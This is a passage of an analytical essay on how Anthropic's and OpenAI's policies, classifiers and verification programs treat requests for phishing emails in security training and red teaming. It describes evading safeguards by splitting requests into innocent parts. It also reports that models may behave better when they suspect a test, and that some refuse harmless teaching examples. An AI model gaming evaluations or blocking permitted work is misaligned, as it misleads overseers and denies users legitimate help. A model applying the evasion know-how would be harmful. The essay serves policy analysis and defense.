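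Anthropic also restricts how employers can use the results of a phishing test. It bans scoring people on their trustworthiness or social behavior without notice or consent, so an employer that has Claude rank its staff by gullibility should at least tell them. If Claude helps decide whether to discipline someone who clicked, a qualified person must review the recommendation, and the employee must be told that AI was involved. These requirements don't apply to a fixed rule that sends everyone who clicks to the same course, because Claude isn't assessing individuals.

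### Rules for agents

An agent is a model that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser or an email account, so it can do more of the work of a phishing campaign than a chatbot that only writes the text. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (March 2026), which predates the current policy, gives examples of what users may not have agents do. It describes these as illustrations of the policy, not a complete list.

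Users may not have an agent generate content that "leads to phishing, social engineering, or fraud". The word "leads" slightly favors the narrow reading, since a harmless test leads to no fraud. The other examples are stricter. An agent may not impersonate individuals without their consent, create websites or domains that imitate legitimate ones, or conduct "mass surveillance across multiple websites" in order to send people messages. The Braunschweig software, which searched the web for thousands of employees and then wrote to them, would come very close to that last description. None of these examples has an exception for authorized tests.

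Anthropic's current policy also restricts live conversations. It requires agents that communicate directly with external users to disclose that they are AI, and it bans using Claude to convince people that they are talking to a human. A test in which an agent poses as a colleague and answers employees' replies would conflict with the ban, even with the employer's approval. A person could still use a script written by Claude, but the same doubts would apply to it as to a written lure.

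### Verification in mid-2026

Besides the policy, Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that detect and block risky requests. Security professionals whose requests are blocked can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Daybreak.

Until October 2026 the program had one level of access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided blocked requests into two categories. "Prohibited use" meant work with almost no defensive value, such as writing ransomware, and stayed blocked for everyone. "High risk dual use" meant work that defenders also do, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, and approved users could have those blocks lifted. The page placed phishing in neither category.

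IRONSCALES, which sells phishing simulations, said in a May 2026 press release that it was the first email-security vendor Anthropic had verified under the program. It said its simulation engine could now use advanced models to research each customer "the way a real attacker would", and that it built its simulations from this research instead of generic templates.

If that is accurate, Anthropic admitted a company whose business includes tailored lures, which would be practical evidence for the narrow reading. But the release is advertising, and it doesn't quote Anthropic or give the terms of the approval. Anthropic may have approved the company for other work, such as testing its filters. The release also claims that attackers can't get the most advanced models, although Anthropic's own misuse study covered 832 accounts that it had banned from using Claude.

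### Three tiers since October 2026

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the version of the program that replaced the single level on 6 October 2026. This version covers the newer Opus and Sonnet models and Mythos, the company's most capable model for cybersecurity.

| Tier | Intended work | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
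| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration tests, red teaming, imitating known attackers, building exploits and attack tools | Organizations whose testers mainly do offensive work | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organizations that test such systems | Up to 25 |

All applicants must verify their identity, describe their work and accept monitoring. Anthropic normally requires them to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. Individuals need a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. For the two higher tiers, organizations must also confirm that they do background checks and use company-controlled devices.

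The evidence for Red Team Access depends on the applicant:

- **An in-house red team** shows that its organization has an established security program, names the team's leader and gives its approximate size. It confirms that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance. It also provides testers' certifications, public evidence of its work or a redacted test report.
- **A testing firm** needs only one proof in its own name, such as a recognized accreditation or credit for a recently discovered software flaw.
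- **A smaller firm without such a proof** must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference with confidential details removed.
- **A government red team** gives the same information about its team and the same confirmation of advance authorization as an in-house team, but doesn't have to document a security program.

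Anthropic doesn't list confirmation of advance authorization among the proofs for testing firms, even though these firms attack other people's systems. The firms still need advance authorization because the Usage Policy's exemption depends on it. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organization.

The confirmation concerns authority over systems. As with OpenAI's program, nobody has to show that the employees who will receive a lure have consented.

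### Why approval doesn't settle the question

The program's page mentions phishing only in connection with secure login. Applicants for the higher tiers must use "phishing-resistant" authentication, meaning a second proof of identity that a fake login page can't capture, and Defense Access requires it from 15 December 2026. Anthropic doesn't list phishing simulations or awareness training among the permitted activities. It also doesn't list phishing among the activities prohibited in every tier, though it does list extortion and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

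The program does include red teaming and the imitation of known attackers, both of which often begin with a phishing email. It would be odd for Anthropic to approve a team for this work but forbid phishing emails, so the program gives the narrow reading some more support.

However, approval changes only which requests Anthropic's cyber safeguards block. The Usage Policy still applies in full, so approval doesn't settle which reading of the fraud clause is correct. Under the broad reading, even a team with Specialized Access may not ask for a phishing lure, while under the narrow reading an authorized trainer may ask for one without any special status.

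Approval may not change how Claude answers a request for a phishing email. The blocks that Anthropic describes mostly concern technical work. On Fable, the widely available version of Mythos, the cyber classifiers stop tasks such as penetration testing and exploit generation, and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cyber blocks than its predecessor in early testing. A persuasive email contains no exploit, so if Claude won't write one, the model itself may be refusing rather than a classifier blocking the request. Anthropic warns that approved users may still encounter both refusals and classifier blocks.

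### Published tests of harmful requests

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on capabilities and safety tests, with each major model. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model responds to prompts relating to the Usage Policy about as well as earlier models did. The policy covers everything from weapons to plagiarism, so the model's handling of phishing could have changed a lot without affecting this overall result much. Anthropic also says that Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation, which for phishing could mean asking whether the user has permission.

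The prominent cyber tests concern flaws in software rather than phishing. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic names evaluations such as ExploitBench and one based on the Firefox browser. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a score of 89.6% for rediscovering published vulnerabilities, which doesn't measure how well the model writes a phishing lure or how often it agrees to write one.

Tests of refusals may also be becoming less reliable, because models may behave better when they identify a situation as a possible test. Some may have done so in Squire's test of marketplace fraud. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 described their situation as a possible test more often than Anthropic's other recent models did, and the company says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

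### Trainers, red teams and sellers

A trainer inside a company doesn't fit neatly into either tier. Defense Access is open to employees who regularly do security work, but Anthropic's list of that work doesn't include teaching colleagues. Red Team Access is for people who mainly attack systems. The trainer could probably get Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days, but nothing on the page suggests that it would help with a phishing lure. She can use the ordinary models and rely on the narrow reading. Before a large campaign, it would be sensible for her to get Anthropic's view in writing and keep a record of who approved the campaign.

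A red-team firm can apply for Red Team Access, but this covers only tests of its own organization. Work for clients needs a second approval, usually as a "managed service", in which the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's program page gave a findings report and patched code as examples. A phishing email to the client's employees is a less obvious example, but it is finished work if a tester has reviewed and edited it. The firm should describe this use in its application, because Anthropic approves each service separately and can remove a member who serves clients without approval.

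Sellers of simulations are in the weakest position. If customers can write their own instructions to the model, Anthropic classes the software as an "unconstrained product" and doesn't yet accept applications for it. Anthropic accepts "constrained products", whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output, but only for defensive work under Defense Access. A tool that automatically sends Claude's lures to a customer's staff wouldn't qualify as constrained unless somebody edited the lures first, because the staff would see raw output.

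In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026), Anthropic explained why it prefers products that give users a model's output without direct access to the model. A user with direct access can steer the model toward harm, while a user who receives only a software patch or a security alert can do much less with it. This reasoning works for patches, but the finished lure in a phishing simulation is the part a criminal would want, so hiding the model behind a fixed interface removes little of the risk.

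A seller can still build on the ordinary models without joining the program, but then only the Usage Policy applies. Its product is allowed only under the narrow reading of the fraud clause and an equally narrow reading of the ban on selling tools for scaled impersonation. Marks & Clerk warn that a company with a product built on Claude may be exposed to its users' conduct, so one customer who sends a "simulation" to another organization's employees could put the seller's access at risk.

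IRONSCALES may be better placed than a newcomer. In October, Anthropic said existing members could keep using their current models under their existing terms. It also said it would move them to a suitable tier for the newer models.

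## How the three levels of request can be told apart

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules leave much to interpretation, and a model usually has only the request to judge by. The request contains some evidence, such as who will receive the message and whom it imitates, but neither company publishes a list of such features. The table below, a proposal based on the studies and rules covered so far, shows what an honest request normally looks like at each level.

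| Feature | Generic example | Lure for an authorized simulation | Message to an identified person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named recipient | None, or an invented one | None; the sending platform inserts names | One real person |
| Personal facts | Invented | A department or role at most | Job, projects, colleagues, sometimes private life |
| Real organization or person impersonated | No | The employer's own departments, with their agreement | Often a colleague or business partner |
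| Working link or login page | No | A blank for the link; the platform supplies the page | Only in a red-team test |
| Volume | One or a few texts | One text for many employees | One text |
| Vulnerable audience | Only as readers of a lesson | No | No |
| Distressing theme | Acceptable with a clear label | No | Only if the person agreed in advance |
| Evidence of authorization | Not needed | Approval from the employer | A contract, and ideally the person's own consent |

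A real person's name and facts about them are the clearest signs that a request is for a tailored message. Someone preparing a slide or a company-wide simulation does not need to tell the model about a particular employee.

Some requests don't fit the purpose the user gives for them. An employer can authorize a test of its own staff but not of its customers, so a lure aimed at pensioners isn't a workplace simulation. A simulation also doesn't need a login page that saves passwords, because it only has to register that somebody typed something. In the 15-month company experiment that Lain and colleagues (2021) report, the employer neither recorded the passwords people typed nor checked whether they were correct. The university in the study by Bethany and colleagues didn't store them either. A trainer doesn't need advice on getting past a spam filter, because an organization can set its own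 mail system to let test emails through. A red team may need both a working password and a way past the filter, which is one reason to require stricter proof from it.

A distressing theme is a warning sign even when the request is legitimate. The Ebola email at UC Santa Cruz was authorized and had an honest purpose, but it still frightened people. A model that steers users away from such themes prevents harm whether or not those users are honest.

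Models don't necessarily sort requests by features like these. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which of the students' requests the models would refuse. A predictor based on a numerical summary of each request's meaning ranked a refused request above an answered one about 83% of the time. A predictor based only on whether the request contained a sensitive word or a claim of authorization did so 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models, which date from 2024, seem to have refused requests that broadly resembled attacks. Such a model could refuse a harmless teaching example because it is about phishing, and write a dangerous message because it reads like office mail.

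### A trainer's three requests

Suppose a security trainer at an insurance company sends all three requests to the same chatbot. The answers suggested here are one reasonable way to handle them, not either developer's policy.

She starts by asking for an annotated example for a slide. The model can write the whole email, with an invented courier, a link that leads nowhere and a note beside each suspicious feature. It has no reason to ask about her purpose, though it could ask what kinds of email her colleagues usually get. Someone could delete the notes, but the email would then be no more useful to an attacker than one from a spam folder.

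The model could also improve the lesson by adding a realistic but harmless email, so that staff practice telling it from the phishing one. It could also add a version of the phishing email addressed to an invented employee, with her job details correct. Francia and colleagues recommend teaching people that personal details don't prove a message is legitimate, and that they should verify it through a portal or contact they already know.

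Then she asks for a lure for next month's simulation. The model could ask which theme management has approved, whether the supposed sender has agreed, what people will see after clicking and when everyone will learn that it was a test. A thief could invent the answers, so they verify nothing, but the questions help an honest trainer, who may discover that nobody has planned the debriefing. In its 2024 draft of the Model Spec, OpenAI listed asking clarifying questions when necessary among the model's default behaviors. In the 2025 edition, it told the model not to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Questions about the campaign's design are compatible with both.

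The model can then write a message about a dull topic such as the vacation policy, in the name of the company's own HR department, and leave the recipient's name, the sender's address and the link blank. It can also draft the page that appears after a click, the debriefing and a notice to the service desk, none of which a thief needs. It should not imitate outside companies or write a page that collects passwords.

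The company's simulation platform fills in the template's blanks when it sends the emails. At Braunschweig, Czybik and colleagues had their model leave a placeholder for the link, which the university's training platform replaced. Using a template keeps the staff list out of the chatbot and leaves the security department in control of the sending. A thief could fill in the blanks within a minute, so the template is safer mainly because it contains no researched facts and no trusted outside brand. The trainer may not need a model if her platform already has a suitable template.

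Her last request is for a message to the finance director, based on the director's public posts. The model should ask whether the director has agreed and what the trainer wants to find out. Without good evidence of agreement, it should not search the posts, pick out useful facts or write the finished message. The test also affects colleagues whose names make the message believable, and they haven't agreed to it. Francia and colleagues treated coworkers' names as other people's personal information and asked participants to give first names only.

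Which safer form would serve the trainer depends on her aim:

- **To show the director her own exposure,** the two of them can look at tailored examples openly, as participants did in the survey by Francia and colleagues. The director could choose the facts herself and say which message would have fooled her.
- **To teach the finance department,** the model can write an annotated message to an invented director at an invented insurer. The trainer should check it first, since Francia and colleagues warn that model-written training examples can be unsafe or overly invasive.
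- **To test the payment process,** the company can announce an exercise in which someone submits a false change of bank details, and see whether anyone calls the supplier's known number.

None of these shows whether the director would click on an ordinary working day, but a single covert email wouldn't show much either. If she would fall for one such message in four, there is a three-in-four chance that she wouldn't click on the test email and everyone would be wrongly reassured.

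A red team with a contract and the director's consent has a better claim to the message itself. The model could draft it from facts the team supplies about her work, and a team member could check and send it.

### Helping freely

In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against having a model sort such requests. "Phishing emails are just regular emails," they write. An email may mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The attachment or the web page makes it an attack, and the model writes the email without access to either. A model would have to refuse to write emails, including ordinary marketing, to refuse every phishing email.

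Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenses belong mainly outside the model, in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They also want people to judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. This added risk is close to zero for a generic lure.

Open-weight models strengthen this case, because people who are refused by one service can turn to an open-weight model, as the Braunschweig researchers did. Campbell and colleagues add that refusals burden defenders who rely on mainstream models more than attackers, who can use unrestricted tools. A refusal may also make a criminal harder to catch if it leads him to leave a service that monitors its users and run a model on an unmonitored computer.

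Cullen (2024) replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They accept that refusing to generate any nude images is a worthwhile tradeoff for many developers, because it burdens honest users less than refusing to write emails would. The same reasoning could support refusing a much narrower class of emails, those that use researched facts about a real person and impersonate someone that person knows, since few marketers need them.

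A rough calculation shows where helping stops being worthwhile. Let h be the share of honest users, B the benefit of an answer to an honest user and U the extra harm it lets a dishonest one do. Helping does more good than harm if

h × B > (1 − h) × U

Suppose nine users in ten are honest and a tailored email saves each of them seven minutes of expert work, worth about $4.03. Suppose also that 10% of targets click and 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, as in the earlier estimates. Helping is worthwhile if a successful fraud takes less than about $15,400. If the thief could get half as many clicks with an open-weight model, the threshold doubles to about $31,000. The inputs are crude, and the calculation leaves out victims' distress and the chance that one thief asks for thousands of emails. It still shows why an email aimed at a finance director, who may be able to approve much larger payments,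 calls for more caution than one aimed at an average victim.

Open-weight models also aren't always a full substitute. The small models in the Braunschweig study often struggled to write well-structured emails until the researchers improved them with help from GPT-4o. That gap may close as open-weight models get better. But workers from scam compounds told Reuters that some criminals use commercial chatbots even when alternatives exist, so a refusal can still slow a scammer down.

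The claim that the text adds little is least convincing for personalized lures, which drew more clicks than generic ones at Braunschweig. Czybik and colleagues also recommend training against personalized lures, so honest trainers have a reason to ask for them. But that training works with an invented employee, so it doesn't require a model to write lures to real ones.

### Refusing realistic lures

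Refusing a request is easiest to defend on behalf of the people who would receive the message. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) sets conditions for deception in security research and treats deceiving people as more problematic than deceiving machines. Under these conditions, researchers should respect people as much as the study's goals reasonably allow, prefer controlled experiments where feasible, and use deception only if the study is valuable enough to justify it.

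An employer could hold itself to the same conditions, though the last one would be hard for many simulations to meet. The large experiments found that training after a click had small, mixed or no benefits. Lain and colleagues (2024) list interrupted work, discomfort and embarrassment among the drawbacks, and their earlier study adds distrust of the employer. Like Lain and colleagues, Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) compares today's phishing tests to early fire drills.

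If a model refuses to write any realistic phishing lure, users gain nothing by lying about their purpose, and no employee receives a deceptive email that the model wrote.

However, employees may receive a phishing test even if a model refuses to write it. Google says that regulations such as FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services, require it to run phishing tests every year. Such a company will use an old template if its chatbot refuses. Bethany and colleagues answer the concern about consent by noting that the university already ran such exercises regularly. That is a weak defense, since employees don't consent to something merely because it happens often, but it does suggest that the exercise would go ahead even if a model refused to write the text.

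In *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research*, a study of designs that deceive or manipulate people, Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues (2025) note that people may consider it ethical for an organization, or outside testers it has hired, to deceive staff to raise security awareness. They recommend judging each case separately by its consequences, the duties involved and the character of those responsible.

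Investors treat simulations as a legitimate business too. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI phishing simulation startup Adaptive Security gets OpenAI funding boost* (2025), OpenAI's Startup Fund invested in a company that helps businesses deal with AI-based social engineering. OpenAI would be unlikely to fund a business it considered abusive, though the investment doesn't settle what its policies allow.

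This view works fairly well in the hard case. Trainers can teach about personalized phishing with labeled examples, without sending one to a real person, but they give up measuring how many employees a tailored attack would catch. Refusals by commercial services wouldn't entirely prevent that measurement or stop a capable criminal, because trainers and criminals could both still use open-weight models.

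### Helping verified users

A developer can also do the check outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that this is because more capable models can both strengthen security and create new risks. Two months later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) said that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

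Campbell and colleagues argue for something similar. In real security work, authorization is explicit, tied to a person's role and open to later checking, and they want models to be able to rely on it. Verification could make that possible, because it requires evidence that is harder to fake than a typed claim and leaves someone to hold responsible if the user lied.

But verifying who someone is doesn't show that they have permission to send a particular message. An approved tester could target a former business partner, and a thief could take over an approved account. The two developers' checks also don't cover whether the email's recipients have consented.

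Approval for each campaign would fill part of this gap. The employer could register the test's theme, dates and approver, and the platform could restrict the emails to a mail domain that the employer has proved it controls. Someone who misused the account could still copy the text but couldn't use the platform to send it to another company's staff. This is a suggestion, not a feature of either program.

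Verification is best suited to requests for tailored lures. Few honest users need them, so a demanding check inconveniences few people, and a mistake can do serious harm. The target's consent should remain a separate condition, because the user's credentials don't show that the target has agreed. Awareness trainers don't need to be verified if they use invented employees.

The argument for helping freely is stronger for generic examples, because a check would burden many honest people and barely slow down a criminal. Simulation lures fall in between. For these, a template on a dull theme seems better than a refusal or an identity check, since it gives the trainer most of what she needs and adds little to what a criminal could write alone.

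### Organizations that can't pass verification

A dental practice with ten employees receives phishing too, but it is unlikely to have a red team. Anthropic asks in-house teams applying for Red Team Access for proof of a security program, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (an audited security standard) or a paid program for reporting flaws that has run for at least 12 months. OpenAI considers "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which favors large companies and well-known researchers over a small dental practice.

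Some organizations may fail to qualify for reasons unrelated to their honesty or size. Anthropic said on the October 2026 version of its program page that it considers an organization's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the organization to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

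If developers demanded verification for every phishing text, the organizations with the weakest defenses would get the least help. The dental practice loses very little if verification is required only for tailored lures, because a simulation in an office of ten measures almost nothing when one click changes the click rate by ten percentage points. The owner would do better to show everyone an annotated example over lunch, explain whom to tell about a suspicious email and require a phone call before any change of bank details. A model can help with all of this without verifying the owner.

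An organization that needs a realistic attack can hire a testing firm. Anthropic advises organizations that rely on outside testers to have the firm apply rather than apply themselves. Hiring a firm costs money, but the client doesn't have to pass the check.

### Requests split into innocent parts

A user can also avoid all these distinctions by never asking for a phishing email. He might ask for a summary of someone's career in one conversation and a polite payment reminder in another, then combine the two. Each request looks ordinary, and in the tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, models gave more help with innocent-looking questions than with openly criminal requests.

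Within one conversation, a model can judge the user's requests together. If the user has supplied a real person's name, facts about her projects and a colleague's writing style, the "short note" he asks for next is a tailored message, even if he doesn't call it one. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models should consider more of the conversation when judging intent, which would help them recognize such requests and avoid refusing defenders.

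When the parts of a request are spread across separate conversations, the developer is more likely than the model to tell the levels apart. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an account is much easier to judge than a single request, because an account may contain hundreds of requests and investigators may be able to link it to an actual attack. OpenAI could consider several requests together when it disabled the accounts whose users had asked about network scanning as well as drafting emails.

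This kind of monitoring can miss a scammer who spreads his requests over several services or does one part on an open-weight model, because no single company sees all of them. It also usually detects misuse after the fact, when the first emails may already have gone out. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2024 that developers had published too little for anyone to tell how well it works.

Reviewing a whole account can also catch honest users. A trainer's account may contain several lures, a list of departments and questions about why people click. Anthropic tells users that a block doesn't by itself mean they have broken its policy, and reviewers should be just as cautious about a suspicious-looking account. If the account also contains a debriefing for staff and a notice to the service desk, the lures were probably for a simulation.
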